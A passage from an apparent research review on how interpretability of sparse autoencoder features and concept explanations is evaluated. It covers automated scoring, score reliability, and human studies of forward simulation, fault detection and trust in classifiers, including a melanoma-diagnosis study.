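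A second language model receives the description and 15 new passages, and lists those it predicts will activate the feature. The score is the share of passages it classifies correctly. Some passages are harder than others, such as one that mentioned the "eleventh round" of a racing series, which contains the right word but with a different meaning.

The result depends heavily on which passages are in the test. Suppose a feature is active in 1,000 passages. The 100 passages that activate it most strongly all mention round shapes, so the language model describes the feature as "round shapes". Only 300 of the other 900 mention round shapes, so the description misses two thirds of the weaker activations. The test has 50 active and 50 inactive passages, and none of the inactive ones mentions anything round.

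| Source of the active passages | Active passages right | Inactive passages right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest 100 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 100% |
| All 1,000 | 20 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 70% |

The description covers only 40% of the passages that activate the feature, yet it scores 100% on one test and 70% on the other. Even the 70% is only 20 points above the 50% that answering "inactive" every time would score.

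### Scoring features without a description

A feature can also get a low score because the language model described it badly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid this with an intruder test, where the task is to pick out the one passage in five that does not activate a feature. The other four activate it at a similar strength. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves for 56 features from a small language model and were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. For the strongest activations, they were right 78% of the time.

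Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, took the same test. The rank correlation between its accuracy on each feature and human accuracy was 0.85, where 1 means identical rankings. Using a small model to measure how similar the passages were took much less compute, but the resulting scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human results.

The correlation of 0.85 is good evidence that a language model can replace a person on this test, but the human judges were the researchers themselves, who know what SAE features tend to look like. They also answered only 10 to 20 questions for most features, so their measured accuracy on any one feature could easily be off by 12 percentage points. This noise lowers the correlation, so the underlying agreement may be higher.

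Paulo and Belrose also tested whether a feature means the same thing when it activates strongly as when it activates weakly. Given four passages that activated a feature strongly and one that activated it weakly, Llama 3.1 70B found the weak one 51% of the time, compared with the roughly 20% expected if strong and weak examples looked alike. But it did no better than chance at finding a strong example among weak ones, which should also have stood out if the weak examples were milder cases of the same concept. A description based on the strongest examples may therefore fit the weaker ones poorly.

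### High agreement with a lower correlation

Jin and colleagues compared the language model they used, GPT-5-mini, with three people. Each person wrote descriptions for 30 features and predicted whether each feature would be active in 15 new passages, for a total of 450 predictions per person. On average, 97.3% of their predictions matched the model's. But the correlation between the scores that people and the model gave each feature averaged only 0.74, and ranged from 0.63 to 0.86.

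Both figures can be true because they measure different things. A match rate of 97.3% leaves 12 disagreements in 450 predictions. In each disagreement, either the person or the model was right, so their scores for that feature move apart by one point out of 15. Suppose the 12 disagreements concern 12 different features:

| Model's score out of 15 | Person's score out of 15 | Number of features |
|---|---|---|
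| 15 | 15 | 6 |
| 14 | 14 | 6 |
| 13 | 13 | 6 |
| 15 | 14 | 3 |
| 14 | 15 | 3 |
| 14 | 13 | 3 |
| 13 | 14 | 3 |

The match rate is 97.3%, but the correlation is only 0.67. All the scores are between 13 and 15, so one disagreement can change a feature's place in the ranking. If the scores were spread evenly from 5 to 15, the same 12 disagreements would give a correlation of about 0.98. The real scores were also close together, averaging about 0.92 for both kinds of SAE in the study.

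The people and the model matched more often than easy questions alone would explain. If each were right 92% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, they would match on about 85% of predictions. They matched on 97.3%, which suggests that they made many of the same mistakes, perhaps because some passages fit the description but did not activate the feature. GPT-5-mini therefore seems to be a good substitute for a person when calculating an SAE's average score, but less reliable for deciding which of two good features is clearer.

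### Scores that change when the test is repeated

The same feature can get a different score when researchers repeat the procedure with different passages. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the collection of text, the random choice of passages, the language model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation:

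ICC = variance between features ÷ (variance between features + variance within a feature)

The variance within a feature comes from scoring it repeatedly under different conditions. An ICC of 1 means each feature gets the same score every time. Van der Ben and colleagues call anything below 0.5 poor. The table shows results for "detection", in which a language model predicts whether a feature is active anywhere in a passage.

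| What changed | ICC on Pythia-160M | ICC on Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of passages | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Collection of text | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Model that writes the descriptions | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the descriptions | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Detection was the most stable of the four scores in the study, but choosing new passages changed it much more than rewording the descriptions did. The ten best features from one random choice of passages overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as two random sets of ten features would. Differences between three kinds of SAE accounted for at most 11% of the variance in any score, and in that case the collection of text accounted for 50%.

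Some of this variation may be legitimate, because a feature for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But scores also changed between two collections of general web text. A low ICC can mean that the features are all about equally clear, just as closely spaced scores lowered the correlation in Jin and colleagues' study. The three kinds of SAE may also be about equally good.

Average scores were much steadier. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. A user can therefore put some trust in the average over hundreds of features, but one good run is not enough reason to choose a single feature for an explanation.

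### Do trained SAEs beat random ones?

If a score measures whether an SAE has found meaningful features, an SAE with random features should do badly. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on language models but kept parts of each SAE from learning. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In a "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move as long as its cosine similarity to its starting value stayed at 0.8 or more. A third version had a fixed, random encoder, so chance largely determined which passages activated each feature.

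The soft-frozen SAE averaged 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE of the same kind. Its features included "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". It also did about as well as the ordinary SAE at changing one fact in the language model without changing others, such as moving Paris to Japan while keeping French as its language. Even with the random encoder, about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

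However, the soft-frozen SAE was only partly random, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees and the encoder could learn freely. The stricter versions did clearly worse on other measures. For one kind of SAE, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 with a fixed decoder and 0.60 with a fixed encoder, while the soft-frozen version reached 0.79. SAEs do learn something, but a high interpretability score is weak evidence that the network uses a feature's direction. A high score means that the passages have something in common, which can happen even when the direction is partly arbitrary.

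### Comparing features with human labels

Image researchers can compare features with labels that people have already written. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used photographs of birds labelled with attributes such as belly pattern, and everyday scenes labelled with objects. For each label, they looked for up to three features that together were active in the images with that label.

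A feature can match a label by coincidence, so they also used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. If a bird's belly changes from solid to striped, the features for "striped" should switch on and those for "solid" should switch off. Their score is

TAPAScore = Δadd − Δrem

where Δadd is the average change in the features for the added attribute, and Δrem is the average change in the features for the removed one. Switching on counts as 1 and switching off as −1, so a perfect score for the birds is 2. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero. An existing score, based on how similar the images that activate a feature are, barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

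Larger dictionaries sometimes matched the labels better but responded less well to the edits. For TopK SAEs on the bird photographs, the match improved up to 2,048 features, while the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, the TAPAScore eventually fell for three of the four kinds of SAE. It kept improving up to 2,048 features for the fourth, a Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

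Part of the gap may be due to chance, since a larger dictionary has more features that could happen to match a label. A large dictionary may also split a concept among more than three features, which this method cannot capture. The test has the advantage of changing the image itself, but it measures agreement with a list of labels that may be incomplete, not whether people understand the features.

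### Features that miss similar inputs

The automated interpretability score also does not measure whether a feature misses inputs it should respond to. A feature for watermelons might be active in a hundred passages about watermelons but inactive in a thousand other passages about them. It can still get a perfect score, because the active test passages come from the hundred and the inactive ones are usually about something else.

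Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model examples that activate a feature and asked it to write ten similar texts. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these texts that activate it. In a sparse autoencoder with a million features, they found 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (about 6%) activated on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth.

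Tian and colleagues ran a blind comparison with human judges to check whether the new texts were really similar. The judges rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of real examples, so poor imitations do not explain most of the failures.

One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a specific feature sometimes activates in place of a more general one. For example, a "mathematics" feature may stay inactive in a passage about algebra because an "algebra" feature is active instead. Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs. The figures exclude many features that were rare or did not activate on shortened texts, including 79% of the features in the largest SAEs, so they may not hold for all of an SAE's features.

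Low sensitivity can make local explanations misleading. If "stripes" is missing from the explanation of a zebra photograph, a user might conclude that the network did not detect stripes. But the network may have detected them while the stripes feature failed to activate, or a more specific feature may have activated in its place.

### Interpretability and steering

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* found that a feature may match the text that activates it but still steer a language model poorly when turned up. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared each SAE's automated interpretability score with how well it steered. A language model judged whether the steered output contained the concept, followed the user's instructions and read fluently.

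The rank correlation between an SAE's interpretability and how well it steers the model was about 0.30 (Kendall's tau). In a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one is also better at steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and was not distinguishable from zero for the least sparse ones. When Wang and colleagues selected the features that most changed the model's next-word predictions, steering improved but the correlation with interpretability disappeared.

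The result concerns only one use, and does not show whether clearer features help people predict a model or find its faults.

### Single neurons and distributed features

Concept-discovery methods assume that people will understand a direction spread over many neurons better than a single neuron, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' ratings support this. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared such directions with single neurons in psychophysics experiments, which measure how people respond to controlled images. Polysemantic neurons are a bigger problem in some networks than in others, so studying only neurons can hide differences between models.

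However, people can score above chance on the usual test for neurons even without informative examples. Participants see images that activate a neuron strongly and images that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating images with middle-ranking ones that carry little information. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another, probably because people could rule out the wrong answer. In an earlier study with the usual images, accuracy had been 83% for the first network and 80% for the second. Subtracting the 60.0% and 53.6% baselines leaves about 23 points for the first network and 26 for the second, which reverses their order.

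*Measuring Per-unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024) reports a high correlation between a machine's answers and people's on the same two-choice task. But people can do well on this task without understanding the neuron. Automating the task does not remove that flaw, because a machine that agrees with people may also do well without understanding the neuron.

Colin and colleagues therefore designed a test that participants could not pass by ruling out a wrong answer. Participants saw examples of an SAE feature, then either clicked where it would be active in a new image or described it in words. The analysis covered 377 people and six image models. On a scale where chance is 50 and a perfect score is 100, clicks scored 86 for a model trained on labelled images and 71 for DINOv2, the lowest of the six. Yet people were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features,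 so confidence is also a poor substitute for testing.

One automatic measure did agree with human performance. The more a model's features were concentrated in small areas of the image, the better people located and described them, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for locating. This is plausible because a compact patch is easier to point to than a diffuse area. But the correlation is based on only six models and compares whole models, so the measure may not identify the clearest features within a model.

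### Language models as simulated users

All these scores evaluate one feature at a time or average over many, but a user needs to understand a whole explanation. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) evaluates complete explanations by having a language model take the user's place and predict another model's output, a task called forward simulation.

Suppose the other model is a classifier that reads short biographies and predicts professions. The simulated user first receives a description of the task and a global explanation that lists the important concepts for each profession. A concept might appear as the words "surgery, operation, procedure, anaesthesia, scalpel". The simulated user then sees some biographies with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with local explanations of which concepts mattered for each prediction. Finally, it predicts the classifier's answers for new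 biographies without seeing explanations, because those could give the answers away. The score is the share of its predictions that match the classifier's, even when the classifier is wrong.

The main experiment covered 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier, explanation method and other settings, and cost about $7. NMF ranked first overall, followed by SAEs and independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions. PCA and a similar method did worse than no explanation. NMF beat no explanation in 65% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. But it beat an explanation based on the layer's own dimensions in only 53%, which is weak evidence that discovered concepts are more useful than neurons.

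Explanations improved the simulated user's predictions only when Poché and colleagues hid the class names, for instance by replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0". With the real names, the simulated user could probably work out the profession from the biography alone. Local explanations added nothing once the simulated user had a global one. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people need both, because these local explanations were lists of concepts in short texts, and a person could learn something new from a concept attribution map on a photograph.

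Simulated users are useful mainly because they can be tested in thousands of settings, which would be impractical with people. One benchmark with human participants needed 1,150 of them. The method rankings were also similar for all three language models that Poché and colleagues used, with NMF first each time.

But language models can agree with each other more than they agree with people. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, the four larger models' scores correlated at 0.85 to 0.91 with each other and at 0.77 to 0.84 with the human scores. Part of this gap could be noise, because each model answered 100 questions per feature and the human answered only 10 to 20.

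Tests with simulated users may also favour explanations that would overwhelm a person. Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants struggled with 32 concepts, whereas a language model can easily read a long list. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that there is no proof people would rank the methods in the same order. Until someone tests this, simulated users are better for ruling out weak methods before a human study than for choosing between NMF and an SAE.

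## Do concept explanations help people predict a model or find its faults?

People who can spot an intruder or name a concept have understood the explanation but may not be able to use it. Researchers have tested usefulness mainly by asking people to predict a model's output on new inputs or to judge which features the model relies on.

### Forward simulation and the utility score

Poché and colleagues gave a language model the forward-simulation task, which is to predict a model's output on new inputs. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) gave the same task to 1,150 people recruited online, with image classifiers as the models to predict.

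In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the model's predictions and, in most groups, an explanation for each image. They then predicted the model's output for seven new images without explanations. The five examples stayed available, so the test did not depend on memory. Colin and colleagues hid the explanations during the test because people could otherwise predict every output without learning anything about the model, for example if the heat maps were red for huskies and blue for wolves.

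A baseline group saw the images and predictions but never any explanations. The usefulness of an explanation method is then

utility = accuracy with explanations ÷ accuracy of the baseline group

with both accuracies averaged over the three sessions. A score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. To check that people weren't simply paying more attention because they had something extra to look at, another group saw heat maps of eye-catching regions, computed without the model. Their scores were close to 1 on all three tasks (0.95, 1.02 and 0.94).

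The highest possible utility score depends on how often people are right without explanations. It is 2 if they are right 50% of the time but only 1.33 if they are right 75% of the time, so scores from different tasks are hard to compare.

Colin and colleagues chose three tasks:

- **Husky or wolf:** InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, had learned from biased photographs to rely on backgrounds such as snow and grass.
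- **Leaves:** A classifier distinguished two plant families whose leaves have similar shapes, so people had to notice details such as the veins or the edges.
- **Kit fox or red fox:** ResNet50, a classifier from 2015, often confused these two species.

In the husky and fox tasks, the model was wrong about half of the images, so participants could not do well just by recognising the animal.

The study tested six kinds of attribution map. Three of them significantly improved people's predictions for huskies and wolves. Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heat map from a late layer, did best, with a utility of 1.34. Three also helped with the leaves. Simple gradient maps scored highest there (1.13), although they had tied for last on huskies and wolves. Colin and colleagues suggest that coarse maps suit large features such as a snowy background, while finer maps suit leaf veins. None of the six helped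 with the foxes.

### Faithful maps were not more useful

Colin and colleagues also checked whether standard faithfulness metrics could have predicted these results. Their main metric was a deletion test that removes pixels instead of concepts. Its relationship with utility was weak and possibly negative. On the two tasks where maps helped, the least useful methods were among the most faithful.

With only six methods per task, the correlation is very uncertain. The study also tested attribution maps rather than concepts, so it doesn't show that deletion tests on concepts are equally uninformative. But it gives a reason not to treat a good deletion score as a substitute for testing people, since a map can highlight the pixels a model relies on in a pattern too scattered for anyone to learn from.

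Similarity between the two fox species is a better explanation for the maps' failure on the foxes than how scattered the maps were. Colin and colleagues estimated each map's visual complexity by how well it compressed as an image file. Simpler maps were more useful for huskies and wolves, but the fox maps were no more complex than the others. The highlighted regions looked much the same in both fox species, and people cannot tell from a highlighted ear whether its size, shape or colour mattered. If this is why the maps failed, concept explanations should help with the foxes, because they are supposed to show what the model detected.

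### Adding local maps to global concepts

Fel and colleagues tested *CRAFT* on the same three tasks. One group saw only the global explanation, the concepts for each class. Another group also saw concept attribution maps for the individual images. They also tested ACE, another global method, for comparison.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (local) | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
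| ACE (global) | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| *CRAFT*, global only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| *CRAFT*, global and local | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

The 1.53 is the average accuracy of people who saw both levels divided by that of the baseline group. The first group was right 90.6%, 97.3% and 95.5% of the time in the three sessions, an average of 94.5%. The baseline group was right 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% of the time, an average of 61.6%. Perfect accuracy would have given a score of 1.62.

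The group that saw only global concepts averaged 84.8%, so the local maps added almost 10 percentage points. They added only 1.5 points for the leaves (from 84.6% to 86.1%), and accuracy fell by 0.6 points for the foxes. Fel and colleagues' table gives no margins of error. If each group had about 30 people, as in the original benchmark, each average comes from about 630 predictions. Chance could then easily explain a gap of 1.5 points, but probably not one of 10.

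Huskies and wolves are a favourable case, because a single rule about the background explains most of the model's behaviour. Anyone who notices that the "wolf" concepts show snow can apply that rule to every new photograph. The maps may have helped by showing that the model relied on the snow in a crop rather than the fur next to it.

The fox results count against the idea that people only needed to know what the model had detected. With *CRAFT*'s concepts, participants were right about 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing and below the baseline group's 60%. Crops of two similar ears may be no more informative than a heat map over them. Or the model's mistakes may not follow any rule that people could learn from 15 examples.

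The baseline and Grad-CAM scores are identical to those in Colin and colleagues' paper, which suggests that Fel and colleagues reused them instead of testing new groups. Some of *CRAFT*'s advantage over the baseline could therefore come from differences between the two sets of participants. This concern applies less to the comparison of *CRAFT* with and without local maps.

### When local explanations are visible during the test

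In a 2021 study using supplied concepts, Schrouff and colleagues also separated global from local explanations. They asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to look at 40 images and predict whether an Inception-family network would label each one "zebra". Everyone received basic information about the network, such as its accuracy and some of its training images. One group received nothing else. A second group also saw global scores for six concepts, including "striped", "savannah" and "horse shape". A third group saw these global scores and local scores for each image, calculated with Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS).

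| Images | No explanation | Global only | Global and local |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Model right | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| People disagreed on the label | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Model wrong | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The global explanation alone did not help and may have done slight harm. Adding local scores significantly raised accuracy, to 0.82. Participants in this group also agreed with each other much more about what the model would do. The improvement was smallest, and not statistically significant, for images the model got wrong. There were only 11 of these, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. The breakdown is also only approximate, because 0.66, 0.65 and 0.68 cannot average 0.69.

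Unlike Colin and colleagues, Schrouff and colleagues left the local scores visible while people made their predictions. If the model gives a photograph almost no chance of being a zebra, ICS has little probability to explain, so all the scores tend to be close to zero. For example, when the photograph showed a cross between a zebra and a donkey, every concept scored about zero and the model did not predict "zebra". A participant could therefore do well by answering "zebra" whenever the scores were high, without understanding why they were high. Some participants wondered whether scores near zero meant that the model would not predict "zebra".

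The rise from 0.65 to 0.82 therefore shows that people can use local scores to work out the prediction those scores explain, but not that they could predict the model's output on another image. *CRAFT*'s 10-point gain is better evidence that people can predict outputs on new images, because participants saw local maps only for earlier images, though the gain appeared on just one of three tasks.

The test may also have been unfair to global explanations. Schrouff and colleagues chose many borderline images, and a summary of the class is little help in predicting whether the model will classify a particular odd-looking animal as a zebra. Some participants who had both kinds of explanation reported using the global scores to decide how much weight to give each local one. For example, they might have given a high local score for "animal" more weight than one for "colour". But no group saw local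 scores alone, so we can't tell from this study whether the global scores helped. *CRAFT*'s evaluation has the same gap, because nobody saw its concept attribution maps without the global concepts.

### Checking for a known fault

Achtibat and colleagues tested whether explanations help people recognise a fault in a model. They trained two versions of VGG-16, another classifier from 2014, and one version learned to use a thick black border around the image. In September 2022, online participants looked at explanations for images with the border and judged whether the border had affected the prediction. Five separate groups of 25 people each saw a different explanation method.

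With Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), participants correctly recognised 89.1% of the cases where the border had an effect and 72.6% of those where it did not. With Grad-CAM, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%. With integrated gradients, they were 53.7% and 49.7%, about the same as guessing.

CRP's weak point was that participants blamed the border in 27% of the cases where it had no effect. This would matter in an audit where most models are sound. If 10 out of 100 models relied on a border, an auditor with these error rates would catch about nine of them but also flag about 25 sound models, so only about a quarter of the flagged models would have the fault. With Grad-CAM, that share would be about 15%.

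Participants' confidence and clarity ratings were a poor guide to how well they did. The integrated gradients group was the least accurate but the most confident, at about 77%, compared with 76% for the CRP group. Participants rated the detailed maps from integrated gradients and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation as the clearest and CRP as the least clear, even though CRP worked best. Achtibat and colleagues suggest that the extra information in CRP may have overwhelmed some people.

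The participants knew about the border before they started, so the study shows that CRP helps people check a suspicion, but not that it helps them discover a fault nobody has thought of. The CRP group also saw several concept maps with reference examples, while the other groups each saw one map per image. Nobody saw the concept maps without the examples, so it is unclear which part helped.

The statistics should also be read with some caution. Achtibat and colleagues write that they chose 25 people per group so that the differences in accuracy would become significant. The wording does not make clear whether they estimated the necessary number in advance, which is good practice, or added people until a difference became significant, which makes false positives more likely. The published margins of error match about 175 independent judgements per figure, or seven from each participant. But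 one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Still, CRP's average lead of 17 points over Grad-CAM is unlikely to be due to these problems alone.

### When simple examples worked better

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) provides the strongest evidence against concept explanations. The researchers generated pictures of two animals built from blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of one pair of legs. They also controlled each animal's colour, block shape, posture and background. When the leg position was ambiguous, Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies blue, so colour could help a classifier tell them apart. Stretchies also tended to have rounder blocks, but only when the legs already made the class clear. Posture and background were unrelated to the class.

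Sixt and colleagues could change one attribute at a time, so they could measure which attributes their network used. Moving the legs altered 42% of its predictions, changing the colour altered 7%, and changing the shape of the blocks altered 4%. Changes to the background and posture altered about 3% to 4%, but in no consistent direction, so they counted as irrelevant.

Each of the 240 participants saw one of three displays, all with the same number of images:

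- **Examples:** A grid of 50 pictures in five columns, ordered from those the network was very certain were Peekies to those it was very certain were Stretchies.
- **Counterfactuals:** Pictures that change step by step as the network's output moves from one class to the other.
- **Concepts:** Five discovered concepts, each shown through pictures with the relevant regions highlighted.

They then judged whether each of the five attributes was relevant to the network. The table gives the percentage of correct answers among the 192 people who remained after exclusions.

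| Attribute | Relevant? | Examples | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | Yes | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour | Yes | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Shape of blocks | Yes | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | No | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | No | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| Average | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

The simple grid of examples did far better than the concepts. Counterfactuals made the legs and colour easier to identify, but on average they did not do significantly better than the grid. They also changed the background very slightly, which led some people to think that the network used the background.

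People who saw concepts did worse than if they had guessed. Always answering "relevant" would have given 60%, and always answering "irrelevant" would have given 40%. The explanations therefore seem to have misled people. Sixt and colleagues also excluded people whose written answers showed a serious misunderstanding, which may have made the concepts look better than they were. The exclusions removed 21 of the 80 people in the concept group, compared with 9 of the 80 who saw examples.

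The written answers partly explain the result. Many people expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently. One participant decided the legs were irrelevant because "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted". Colour and shape cover the same pixels, so highlighting a region cannot show which of them matters. Neither point explains why 81% of the concept group thought the background was relevant when the network largely ignored it.

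*CRAFT* and CRP did better in their own studies partly because of the task. A snowy background or a black border lies in a different part of the image from the animal, so a map can separate them. Sixt and colleagues deliberately made their test hard by designing pictures with overlapping features, and they predicted before the study that concepts would do badly. Features can overlap in real images too. A photograph of a face, for example, contains evidence of both race and gender in the same pixels.

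The concepts may also have been worse. Sixt and colleagues factorised the activations of an invertible network. Those activations can be negative, so the researchers could not use the non-negative matrix factorisation that *CRAFT* uses. Even the five concepts most correlated with the network's output had correlations of only 0.21 to 0.34. Because these correlations were so weak, the researchers did not present any concept as evidence for one class or the other. A method that found concepts more strongly correlated with the output, or stated how much each one contributed, might have misled fewer people.

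The comparison group also had an advantage, because its members saw 50 images sorted by the network's certainty and could compare the most typical Peekies with the most typical Stretchies. Colin and colleagues' baseline group saw only 15 unsorted examples over three sessions. *CRAFT*'s lead might have been smaller if that group had seen a larger, well-organised set. Ramaswamy and colleagues also found little or no advantage for concepts over example images.

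### Recent studies of text classifiers

These image studies date from 2021 and 2022, and the named models use designs from 2014 or 2015, except for Sixt and colleagues' network. Two studies from 2025 tested discovered concepts in text classifiers, but neither compared global, local and combined explanations.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, built ECO-Concept, a text classifier that predicts from concepts. It adds up how strongly the words in a text match each concept, then calculates the class scores as weighted sums of these totals. During training, one language model summarises what the strongest examples of each concept have in common, and a second marks the words in other texts that fit the summary. Further training then makes the concept respond more closely to the marked words. ECO-Concept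 discovers its concepts without human labels, but a language model's judgement of what is understandable shapes them.

Sun and colleagues tested forward simulation with 24 people, using 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles. Participants first classified each text without an explanation, then saw an explanation and predicted the model's output.

| Explanation | Beer reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|
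| None | 80.8% | 70.8% |
| ConceptSHAP | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 78.3% |
| Cockatiel | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 86.7% |

Cockatiel applies non-negative matrix factorisation to a text classifier, and ProtoTEx compares each text with prototypes learned from the training data. Three people answered each question, so each method's figure should represent 60 answers. ECO-Concept's lead over Cockatiel would then be one answer for the beer reviews and two for the news articles, which is far too little to show that ECO-Concept is better.

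The gains over no explanation are larger, but they have the same problem as in Schrouff and colleagues' study. While predicting, participants could see explanations that showed how much each concept contributed to each class, so they could get the right answer by choosing the class with the largest contributions. Everyone also read each text first without an explanation and then with one, so they had more time to think before the second answer. Colin and colleagues had criticised an earlier study for always using this order.

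In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced CLVQ-VAE, which replaces the activations for each word at one layer with the nearest vector from a learned list. A decoder uses these vectors and, to a lesser extent, the original activations to rebuild the activations at a later layer. Each vector is a concept, so every word belongs to exactly one concept, as each image segment does in ACE.

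Fourteen people guessed whether a model had classified each of 19 film reviews as positive or negative. They saw only a word cloud for the concept assigned to the word that most influenced the prediction, not the review itself. Their guesses matched the model 78.2% of the time with CLVQ-VAE and 54.1% with a clustering method. The model was wrong about roughly half of the reviews, so people could not have scored this well just by identifying the reviewer's true opinion.

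The result is less certain than it would be with 266 independent answers per method. Participants agreed closely with each other about CLVQ-VAE's word clouds, so its score depends mostly on which 19 reviews the researchers chose. Its score of 78.2% is equivalent to about 15 of the 19 reviews, compared with about 10 for clustering.

A word cloud can also reveal the prediction without explaining it. Garg and colleagues found that the word "entertainment" fell under a mostly negative concept in a negative review and a mostly positive one in a positive review. The activations for a neutral word may already reflect the tone of the whole review at the layer CLVQ-VAE uses. Someone who sees a cloud of negative words could then guess the model's prediction correctly without learning what in the review led to it.

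## What have user studies shown about trust?

An explanation can help people predict what a model will do and still lead them to follow it when they shouldn't. In most studies of trust, people see a model's answer before making their own decision, such as whether a mole is cancerous. Researchers use "trust" to refer to several different measures, and one can rise while another falls.

Stated trust is what people report on a questionnaire, confidence is how sure they are of their own answer, and reliance is how often they follow the model. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, points out that people may rely on a system too much because they trust it, but also by mistake or to avoid responsibility for a decision. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls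 over-reliance and under-reliance.

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no cases and gets 80 right. Four users see its answers and can overrule them.

| What the user sees | Follows right answers (of 80) | Follows wrong answers (of 20) | Total followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 70 | 8 | 78 | 82 |
| Persuasive explanation | 76 | 16 | 92 | 80 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 76 | 4 | 80 | 92 |
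| Explanation that disguises errors | 60 | 20 | 80 | 60 |

The persuasive explanation would probably raise stated trust, and it raises reliance from 78 cases to 92. But the user also accepts eight more of the model's 20 errors and makes fewer correct decisions than with no explanation.

The total number of cases in which a user follows the system's advice is also a poor guide. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several signs of excessive reliance, including accepting advice more often than the system is right and accepting wrong advice more readily than correct advice. The user in the last row shows only the second of these two signs.

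*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that people who trusted an AI system more tended to take more of its good advice, but they were less likely to keep their own correct answers when its advice was wrong.

### Clinicians and familiar medical terms

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) presents a classifier based on the vocabulary dermatologists share for describing moles. Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 images with characteristics such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of the mole. The model is designed to detect these characteristics, and it diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two that indicate the disease. Each explanation names the characteristics and outlines where they are in the image, so the explanations are local and use supplied concepts.

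A group of 116 clinicians diagnosed images first without help, then with the model's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and the explanation. Without help, their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles) was 66.2%.

| Measure | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% | No |
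| Agreement with the model | 77.1% | 79.5% | Yes |
| Agreement when the model was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% | No |

Clinicians' stated trust and confidence rose significantly, although accuracy hardly changed. The explanations may have made clinicians accept more errors. The margin of error for the change in accepted errors runs from a fall of 1.2 percentage points to a rise of 10.9, so the study cannot rule out a serious increase.

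Chanda and colleagues report that trust rose by 17.5% and confidence by 12.3%, but the average scores in the paper rose by only 3% to 4%, from about 6.7 to 7.0 for trust and from about 7.5 to 7.8 for confidence. The larger figures probably come from averaging the percentage change for each image. For example, if one score rises from 2 to 4 and another falls from 4 to 2, the changes of +100% and −50% average +25%, although the mean score stays the same. Everyone also saw the explanations last, so practice could account for part of the rise.

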